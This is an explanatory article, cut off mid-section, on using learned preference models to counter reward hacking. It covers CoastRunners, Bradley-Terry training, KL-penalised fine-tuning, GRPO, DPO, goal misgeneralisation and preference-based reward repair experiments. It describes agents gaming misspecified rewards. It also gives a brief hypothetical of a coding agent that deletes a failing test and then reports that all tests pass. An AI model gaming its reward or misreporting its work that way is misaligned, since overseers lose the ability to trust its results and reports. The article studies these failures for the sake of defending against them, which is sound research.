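# Preference models as a defence against agents pursuing misspecified goals

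## What problem are preference models meant to solve?

A preference model is a neural network that scores behaviour by how likely people are to prefer it. Many papers call it a reward model. Engineers train it on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two samples of behaviour, such as two short video clips or two written answers, and the network learns to predict these choices. Its scores supply a training signal for tasks where nobody can write down a good one. Researchers have also proposed preference models as a defence against a known failure of machine learning, in which a system trained on a badly written measure of success learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

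### Policies, rewards and proxies

The failure occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and takes an action, such as a push on the joystick. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a map from everything the agent has seen and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. The agent also receives a reward, which is a number, at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole attempt. When the agent is a language model, such as a chatbot, its observation is the conversation so far and its actions are the words it produces. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained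 model to change how it behaves.

The true objective is what the designers want an agent to achieve. In a board game, success is easy to measure because the rules determine who wins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the contrasting example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. Designers in that position train the agent on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective.

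A proxy can differ from the true objective and do no harm, so "misspecified" needs a stricter sense. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, supply one. Write J(π) for how well a policy π does, on average, by the true objective. Let π_proxy be the policy that earns the most proxy reward and π_true the policy that does best by the true objective. The proxy is misspecified when

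J(π_proxy) < J(π_true).

A misspecified goal is a proxy reward for which the highest-scoring policy does worse on the true objective than some other policy the agent could have had. An agent pursuing such a goal tends to raise the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. This is called proxy gaming, reward hacking or specification gaming.

### The CoastRunners boat

The standard example of a misspecified goal comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on that score. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets repeatedly and timing its circles to hit them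 as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The learning algorithm had worked as intended. DeepMind (2020) blames the points for targets, which act as a shaping reward, a small reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they belong to one special mathematical class, and in CoastRunners the best policy for points was to go in circles. The people who chose the score had assumed that it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and had put the game into an internal benchmark on that basis.

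In the usual practice, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe it, a designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does, and edits the reward to remove the incentive for whatever went wrong. They conjecture that this can eventually produce a usable reward, but that it is slow and ad hoc, and depends on expertise that many people who know the task do not have. In their example, a traffic controller rewarded for the mean speed of the cars can do well by having vehicles block the on-ramps, so that nobody slow joins the motorway. Such loopholes are hard to list in advance, even though each is obvious once somebody has seen it.

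### The proposal and its three claims

OpenAI named human feedback as one possible remedy and guessed that a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling. The following year, Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a working method. While the agent acts, a person compares pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a network learns a reward from the comparisons. The agent trains at the same time on this learned reward instead of a hand-written one. Leike and colleagues then made the method a research agenda, which they describe as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The preference model learns from people what to achieve, and reinforcement learning finds a way to achieve it.

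They wanted a single solution to every problem that arises because an agent's incentives differ from its user's intentions. They argue that a suitable reward must exist whenever acceptable behaviour is possible, because one could reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is acceptable. They acknowledge that this proves very little about practice, since a network might be unable to represent such a reward or to learn it from a feasible number of judgements. They also say that success is not guaranteed.

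The case for trying rests on three claims. The most basic is that people can recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify. Anyone who watches the boat in the lagoon can see that it is not racing, even without a formula for racing. Leike and colleagues turn this into an explicit assumption that a machine can learn users' intentions accurately enough. They argue that most humans learn what other people want, and that networks have done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples.

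That assumption requires that what the person sees contains what matters, and that the network extends the person's judgements correctly to behaviour nobody has compared. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the first condition fails, no function of what the person saw can express how desirable the behaviour was. On the second, Leike and colleagues concede that networks often perform poorly outside their training data, which they consider relevant to their assumption but not in contradiction with it. That seems optimistic, because an agent in training keeps producing behaviour unlike anything in that data.

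The proposal also assumes that judging behaviour is easier than producing it. If so, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. A Go player who wins may be unable to say which moves won the game, but under this method the agent has to work that out and the user only has to judge the result. Leike and colleagues compare this to a problem in computer science, where finding a round trip that visits each point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They claim only that judging is easier for "many tasks". They say a bare yes-or-no answer is no easier to grade than to give, though they think judging is easier if the user also asks for an explanation. Christiano and colleagues add that people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and that their agents needed feedback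 on less than 1 per cent of their behaviour.

This approach assumes a judge who can tell good work from work that only looks good. The round-trip analogy slightly overstates how reliable that judgment is, because a glance at a two-second clip is less exact than a round-trip check. Leike and colleagues accept that people cannot judge machine code, or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem, without help, and suggest that agents trained on simpler tasks assist with the evaluation. They leave open whether errors would build up from one agent to the next.

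The remaining claim, that fresh comparisons can catch exploits as the agent finds them, bears most directly on proxy gaming. A written score rewards circling in the lagoon throughout training. With a learned reward, a rater sees a clip of the boat circling and ranks it below a clip of a boat racing, which lowers the network's score for circling. Leike and colleagues note that nobody can correct the loopholes in a preference model once it stops receiving feedback. Christiano and colleagues had already seen a Pong agent trained only on early comparisons settle into endless volleys.

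The correction works only if the exploit appears among the clips that raters see, the raters recognise it, and their labels arrive before the agent has drifted too far. The agent must also keep producing better behaviour to compare with the exploit. According to Casper and colleagues, this last condition can fail because behaviour that the preference model overrates becomes steadily more common in the feedback data while behaviour that it underrates disappears, and the error becomes hard to fix once the policy no longer generates alternatives. They add that developers of language models often collect comparisons, train the preference model and train the policy one after another. The preference model is then least accurate on the behaviour that the policy ends up producing, and developers usually respond by collecting new labels at intervals. So an agent trained on human preferences was not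 necessarily monitored for exploits while it learned.

### Does the method only move the problem?

A sceptic can accept all three claims and still object that preference models only move the misspecification elsewhere. Designers no longer write the reward, but they still choose the raters, the instructions, the clips and the network, and training can amplify a mistake in any of these choices. Casper and colleagues make the fullest case for this objection. They call the standard way of fitting a preference model "a doubly-misspecified problem" because one person's values, which depend on context and change over time, are hard to express as any reward function, and a single function cannot represent many people who disagree. In three well-known language-model projects, agreement between raters, or between raters and researchers, ranged from 63 to 77 per cent. The usual methods treat the disagreement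 as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

Comparisons can mislead even with one rater. In an example from the same survey, the evaluator always values an action of type A at 1. The evaluator values an action of type B at 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but overlooks its merit in the other 60 per cent and values it at 0. B averages 4, yet A wins most of the comparisons, so a model trained on them will favour A. Casper and colleagues also point out that raters' approval differs from benefit, and that an agent can exploit the difference. They class most of these problems as fundamental, meaning that improving the method would not fully remove them.

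Formal work supports the suspicion. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, so that a gain on one can be a loss on the other. They prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. They conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best viewed as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar warning, based on statistics, that a good fit to the comparisons is not enough to establish what happens once a policy optimises the fitted model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, extend the point to rewards from AI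 judges and to verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as unit tests. They regard all of these rewards as imperfect proxies.

An imperfect proxy can still be an improvement. Casper and colleagues list among the advantages of preference models that they can reduce reward hacking relative to hand-written proxies. A toy case from Skalse and colleagues shows that a proxy need not be complete to be much safer. A robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally. If the proxy gives credit only for the attic, a robot that cleans the attic alone outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, but leaves the house dirtier. If the proxy gives equal credit for the attic and bedroom, and the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms, the robot can no longer raise its score by cleaning less, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen. Crediting more rooms does not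 always prevent errors. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, a proxy that credits all three equally ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the related argument that, in real tasks, a written reward may lead to very poor behaviour even if it is wrong about only a few situations. Human comparisons could then correct the reward in those situations and leave the rest unchanged. On this view, a preference model can work alongside the written reward.

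Designers routinely correct written rewards too, but a preference model changes who can make the correction and how much effort it takes. A rater who could never debug a reward function can still tell which of two boats is racing. The relocation objection therefore seems right as a warning against treating the learned reward as the true objective, but rather weak as a reason to prefer the written one. Leike and colleagues wrote that better preference models can in principle solve reward gaming, but they called the question of whether this holds in practice "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach.

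### When the reward is right and the agent still learns the wrong goal

Some agents pursue the wrong goal even when their reward is specified correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and competently ran to the end of the level.

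In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback an agent receives is correct but fits more than one goal, and the agent learns one that its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which the feedback is incorrect. The two can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, when a designer gets the goal wrong and the agent then generalises badly from it.

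A better reward does not fix this, because policies that earn the same reward in training cannot be distinguished by that reward. On every CoinRun training level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. Replacing the score with a flawless preference model would change nothing, because a rater who watches clips from those levels sees the same behaviour whichever goal produced it. Showing the agent its reward does not help either. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following despite repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past rewards.

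Training on a wider range of situations helps. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement once just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that if situations that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal is still close to optimal by the usual standard of average reward. It proposes training for the situation in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Agents trained this way misgeneralised less often in experiments, though some still did. Extra situations help only if the reward gives the agent the right feedback in them.

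A further complication is that fine-tuning starts from an agent that has already learned something. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach one kind of object, then trained most of them again on another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to shapes and colours from the first, even when the second goal did not include them. If the result carries over, fine-tuning against a good preference model may leave traces of a bad earlier reward. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the experiments used toy mazes and no preference model.

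It can be hard to tell which failure a language model shows. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen few harmful requests in fine-tuning and had learned to be informative regardless of harm. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers and trained the model to give them.

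### Three gaps

The InstructGPT case turns on whether the raters' judgements matched what the designers wanted, which is one of three places where a training signal can part from intent:

- Between the written reward and intent. CoastRunners gives points for targets, and the designers wanted a finished race.
- Between the preference model and human judgements. The network might give a high score to some odd pattern of spray and wreckage that no rater would pick.
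- Between human judgements and intent. Raters who see only two seconds of film might pick the boat that looks fastest, though it is heading the wrong way.

Goal misgeneralisation lies outside this list, because there the signal can be right and the agent still learns something else from it.

An agent trained only on a written reward is exposed to the gap between that reward and what its designer intended. Replacing the reward with a preference model removes this gap but introduces two others, one between the designer's intent and the raters' judgements, and one between those judgements and what the model learns from them. A designer who keeps both signals has to deal with all three. The defence succeeds where the new errors do less harm than the old one, or are easier to find and fix. Experiments differ in which gap they can measure. Many use a simulated judge whose choices follow the task's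 real score exactly, so judgements and intent agree by construction. Such experiments can test how faithfully a preference model learns from comparisons and how far an agent can exploit its mistakes, which is called over-optimisation, but they can't test what happens when raters are wrong.

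## How is a preference model trained and used to fine-tune an agent?

Training with a preference model is a loop. People compare samples of the agent's behaviour, the preference model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning raises the score the model gives the agent. People then compare new samples from the updated agent.

### Collecting the comparisons

For a game or a robot, a sample is all or part of a trajectory, the record of what an agent saw and did in one attempt at a task. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips at a time and let them prefer one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and with very short clips, the contractors spent most of their time working out what was happening. The researchers chose the pairs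 by training several networks on different random draws from the comparisons and picking pairs on which the networks' predictions disagreed. They call this a crude way to find informative comparisons, and on some tasks it made performance worse.

For a language model, a sample is a response to a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, which gave the later stages a reasonable starting policy. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the preference model overfitted after a single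 pass. It predicted new choices much better once the team processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

The final stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the preference model alone scored the policy's responses. The team could repeat the loop with comparisons of the newest policy's responses, but most of their comparisons came from earlier policies trained by imitation.

### From choices to scores

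The preference model takes a sample and returns a number, r. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. They score a clip by adding up the rewards at each step, so the network learns a reward for single steps from choices between whole clips.

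Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For one pair, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the network scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1.5), or 0.82. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the person chooses B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.18, the loss is 1.70, and the gradient on the two scores is about four and a half times as large. If 82 out of 100 people choose A, a difference of 1.5 gives the lowest average loss, so training makes the gap between two scores reflect how often people agree.

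The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores, making them 12.0 and 10.5, changes neither. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies, and engineers have to choose it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. A high score means that people would probably prefer this response to the alternatives, but all the responses, including this one, could be bad. In the language-model case, the comparisons also never set a response to one prompt against a response to another, so they don't determine how scores for different prompts relate.

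The formula assumes that raters almost never err when the difference between two scores is large. At a difference of 10, a single mistake would produce a loss of 10, fifty times the loss in the example above. Christiano and colleagues relaxed this assumption by supposing that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which limits the loss from one mistake to about 3. Giving each response a single score also forces all responses into one order. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

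In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, preference models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of the raters they had learned from and 69.6 per cent of the choices of other raters. These results are respectable, since the raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but they give little evidence of how well the models predict people's judgements of responses that a policy produces in pursuit of a high score.

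### Fine-tuning on the score

The usual fine-tuning objective has two parts. The policy π should earn a high expected preference score, and it should stay near a reference policy π_ref, usually the one from which fine-tuning started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is π's response to it, and E is the average over both. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) distance is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over π's responses. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two policies can change its value.

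The coefficient β sets how many points of preference score the policy loses for each unit of KL distance from the reference policy. If a prompt has two possible answers, which score 2.0 and 0.5, and the reference policy gives each half the time, its average score is 1.25. A new policy that gives the better-scoring answer 90 per cent of the time averages 1.85, a gain of 0.60, and its KL distance from the reference policy is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. With β at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.02, far less than the gain, so the change is worthwhile. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so keeping the reference policy would be better.

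Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, since the network's scores are most trustworthy for behaviour similar to what people compared. The penalty may not protect the true objective, and any protection depends on having a decent policy to stay near. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues credit such a penalty with good results in language models, but they study control tasks where no high-performing reference policy exists.

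In practice, β varies widely. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a fixed value of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for a preference model with 70 billion parameters on the reasoning that better preference models are harder to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, reports 0.001. These figures are hard to compare because the size of the reward differs between projects. But DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps in its first stage of reinforcement learning. When the reference is updated like this, the penalty limits how quickly the policy changes but hardly limits the total change over training.

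An algorithm still has to work out which responses to encourage. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. PPO makes responses more likely if they beat the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt. The policy samples a group of responses, the reward function scores them, and each response i receives an advantage:

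A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is about 0.61, and the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely, but there is a limit on how much weight a single update can give to a change in probability. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question. The method needs less memory because it has no critic, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that it often needs many more samples per prompt.

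GRPO accepts scores from any source, and Umer and colleagues describe it as the standard algorithm for training on fresh samples. Subtracting the group's mean suits preference models because it removes the arbitrary zero point of their scores. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. If the gaps between the four scores above shrank to hundredths of a point but kept the same proportions, the advantages would be the same, and the policy would train just as hard on what may be noise in the preference model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division.

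### Best-of-n and direct methods

A preference model can also improve an agent's output without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n responses, the preference model scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, so removing the preference model undoes the effect, but each answer takes n times as much computation to produce.

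Choosing the highest-scoring of n samples is still optimisation against the preference model. Suppose 1 response in 100 contains a trick that the preference model scores above everything else. Without filtering, the policy shows the trick 1 per cent of the time. With filtering and n at 100, it shows the trick about 63 per cent of the time, because that is how often at least one sample contains it.

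Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the other way round and trains the policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. It exploits the fact that the policy which best satisfies the KL-penalised objective reveals the scores behind it, because each response's score equals β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the constant cancels:

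P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)]).

Training then minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before, but adjusts the policy's own probabilities. This makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference policy.

Umer and colleagues note that DPO and similar methods learn from fixed or periodically refreshed pairs and give up the continuous exploration of reinforcement learning. This probably both helps and weakens the defence, because a policy that does not search for high-scoring responses has less opportunity to discover an exploit, but training does not correct an exploit that is missing from the pairs. DPO also leaves no separate score that a designer could inspect or combine with a written reward. On ordinary chat, the choice of method seems to matter little. Umer and colleagues report that, starting from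 the same model, DPO won 40.3 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for length, and GRPO with their larger Bradley-Terry model won 41.9 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge.

### What the preference model gets to score

A coding agent might delete a failing test and then report that all tests pass. A preference model that receives only the report can't penalise the deletion, because the report doesn't mention it. The model would have to score the agent's trajectory, which includes the actions it took before writing the report.

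According to Baldo and colleagues, most preference models for language models score only the final response and ignore the reasoning written before it. For R1, DeepSeek used a helpfulness model that scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, and a safety model that scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Baldo and colleagues found that patterns their preference model rewarded in responses also spread to the unscored reasoning, because a model bases its response on its reasoning.

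Whole trajectories give a rater more to judge and take longer to evaluate, but they avoid a problem with fragments. A rater may favour a clip because the boat is heading somewhere promising, even though the summed reward within the clip is low. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that choice wrongly counts as evidence that the clip has a higher summed reward than the alternative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for comparisons of whole trajectories for roughly this reason.

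### Replacing, adding to or correcting the written reward

Christiano and colleagues replaced the written reward completely, so the network had to learn everything about the task from the comparisons, including what the written reward already had right.

A designer can instead train the preference model separately and add its score to the written reward. Because the two scores are on unrelated scales, the designer has to choose how much weight to give the preference score. Suppose circling the lagoon in CoastRunners earns 1,200 points and racing earns 1,000, while the preference model scores racing 5 points higher. The boat will keep circling unless the designer multiplies the preference score by more than 40. DeepSeek largely avoided this problem by using different rewards for different tasks. In R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, the formula for the total reward is a sum, but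 automatic checks graded mathematics, coding and logic, while preference models graded general requests. DeepSeek also used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, having found that longer training on it may lead to reward hacking.

The remaining option is to learn a correction. In the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Preference-Based Reward Repair, the agent trains on

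r_corrected = r_proxy + g,

where g is a network. This looks like addition, but the researchers fit g with the written reward already in the formula, so g has to learn only what the written reward gets wrong. They train a policy on the current reward, ask for comparisons between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, refit g, and repeat. The reference policy here can be a simple set of rules or an older controller, and it need not be very good.

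The loss for g has three terms. The first is the cross-entropy loss for the corrected reward. The second keeps g near zero on pairs that the written reward already ranks as the person does, so that the correction doesn't change the parts that work. The third applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory. If a rater prefers racing in the example above, g could either add more than 200 points to racing or take more than 200 away from circling, and the third term favours the penalty on circling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues justify this by observing that most known cases of reward hacking involve a written reward that is too high for some behaviour. They weaken the second and third terms as training goes on, in case a particular reward is too low instead.

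Repairing a written reward seems the best fit for misspecified goals, but it requires a reward that is already mostly right. For a request such as "write a kind reply to this letter", there may be no such reward to repair.

### Labels from people and labels from AI models

The comparisons can also come from an AI model. For R1's helpfulness model, DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge pairs of responses. It queried the judge four times per pair and shuffled which response came first, because AI judges can favour a response for its position. It averaged the four judgements, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths overall, so that the new network would not learn to reward answers just for being long. This produced 66,000 pairs. For safety, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe"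 or "unsafe", which give the network an absolute standard that comparisons cannot provide.

AI labels are cheap enough to collect for each new policy, which helps catch new exploits. But they also put another model between the preference model and human judgement. If the AI judge is biased towards confident prose, the preference model will learn that bias as if it were a human preference. Researchers still use human experts when they specifically need expert judgement. For example, Baldo and colleagues train a counselling model against a preference model whose comparisons derive from clinical psychologists' annotations.

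### The shift to verifiable rewards and rubrics

By 2026, developers relied much less on preference models to train language models. Baldo and colleagues write that developers mostly trained earlier language models with preference models, but that verifiable rewards are now the standard. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than a learned score, so developers can train against them for much longer. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it used no neural reward models on R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken substantial resources.

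Rubrics are now used for some open-ended tasks, which automatic checks cannot grade. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for a response, such as "asks the patient only one question at a time". An AI judge grades the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the grades into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes strong dependence on the quality of the judge as the drawback of this approach. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) finds that moderately sized language models often struggle to follow complicated grading instructions, so its method trains the judge first. Several leading AI models grade sample responses, the median grade on each criterion becomes the target, and the judge is rewarded for matching it.

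*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped preference models that output a single score. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train specialist models, and simple checks or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, it wrote rubrics and used a generative reward model, which reasons in words before it gives a grade, to judge trajectories. The same network serves as policy and judge, and training improves both abilities together. DeepSeek claims that this makes the scoring highly robust and needs only a small set of human annotations. However, the network may fail to notice in its grading the same mistakes that it makes in its answers.

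A rubric is a reward written in ordinary language, which brings back the gap between what designers write and what they want. Baldo and colleagues argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a preference model can capture qualities that people recognise but cannot list. They cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly with one another even when rating responses with a shared rubric. For counselling and creative writing, they therefore keep a Bradley-Terry model as the main reward and subtract penalties for bad habits that another AI model detects during training.

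## Do learned preferences correct a wrongly specified reward in simulated tasks?

In games and simulators, unlike in most real tasks, researchers can compute the true objective, hide it from the agent during training, and use it afterwards to measure how well the agent did. They can also use it to simulate a rater who knows which of two attempts is better, so they can collect thousands of comparisons with almost no effort.

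### Recovering a hidden score

In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a usable reward, not a wrongly specified one. They hid this reward from the agents, trained them on comparisons alone, and measured how well they performed on the hidden reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, agents did slightly better than with the real reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

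The same team found Atari games harder. They collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games and also used simulated raters. In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched agents trained on the game score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved a lot but never matched those trained on the score. Human labels usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often gave results similar to those from 40 per cent fewer simulated labels.

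Enduro and Q\*bert were exceptions. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the one trained on the score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

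Human comparisons can evidently stand in for a score at low cost. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of labour for an Atari game at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. With 900 comparisons in under an hour, they also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no score existed. But each result with human labels came from a single run, and the researchers had adjusted the tasks to suit the method. They removed a penalty for large torques from the robot tasks because a person watching a clip can't see torque, so raters could not have conveyed the penalty even if it had mattered to the designers.

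In a follow-up, agents did exploit flaws in the learned reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used up to 6,800 comparisons per game on nine games, 500 of them before the main training began. Most of the comparisons came from a simulated rater. The agents also learned from recordings of an expert player, which they needed in games where random exploration makes no progress. With about 1,000 comparisons, they beat pure imitation of the expert in seven of the nine games, and they reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro.

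Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward networks from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. No game showed a significant improvement over training with a reward that kept changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes in the learned reward, which rose steeply while the game score collapsed. When the rater kept providing comparisons during training, they saw only temporary drops of this kind, because the rater could mark down an exploit once it became common.

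This is good early evidence that fresh comparisons can catch exploits. It also shows that an agent can game a reward learned from error-free labels, since these networks were trained on labels from the game score.

Labels from human contractors did clearly worse than simulated ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but Ibarz and colleagues found that they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. The resulting reward trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

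### Four written rewards and how agents game them

Neither team started its agents with a wrong reward, so neither tested whether comparisons can fix one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in four tasks where training on the written reward reliably produces bad behaviour. They compared their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), with several alternatives.

| Task | What the written reward measures | What the designers want | What an agent trained on the written reward does |
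|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Health and economic outcomes | The same, at a tolerable political cost | Keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected |
| Insulin dosing | Mainly the cost of insulin and hospital visits | Low health risk for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Highway traffic | Average speed of all vehicles | Short average commutes | Blocks the on-ramp, so that traffic already on the highway stays fast |
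| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that have been watered | Stays on a sprinkler square that makes the tomatoes look watered |

The pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks come from a reward-hacking benchmark that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published in 2022. They run on detailed simulators, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the insulin simulator. The tomato task is a toy problem from the 2017 collection AI Safety Gridworlds, in which an agent walks around a small grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rearranged the tomatoes to make the task harder.

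Each task also has a reference policy, which is safe but not very good. For lockdowns, it imitates what governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic. For insulin, it imitates a handful of runs by a conventional automatic controller, and for traffic, a handful of runs by a standard model of human driving. For tomato watering, it learned from the true reward on a grid with only a few of the tomatoes, so it waters three and ignores the rest.

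In three tasks, the agent begins training as a copy of the reference policy. In the tomato task, it begins from random settings because an agent that started from the reference policy did not game the written reward. So whether a misspecified reward does harm can depend on where training starts.

### How PBRR repairs a reward

PBRR adds a learned correction, g, to the written reward. Because g starts at zero, the first agent trains on the written reward alone and learns to game it. In each round, the researchers record k attempts by the current policy and k by the reference policy, then ask for comparisons between every attempt in one group and every attempt in the other, k² in total. They then refit g from scratch to all the comparisons collected so far.

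Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set k at 19 for the traffic and tomato tasks, 39 for the insulin task and 79 for the lockdown task. A round takes k² comparisons, which is 361, 1,521 or 6,241 depending on the task.

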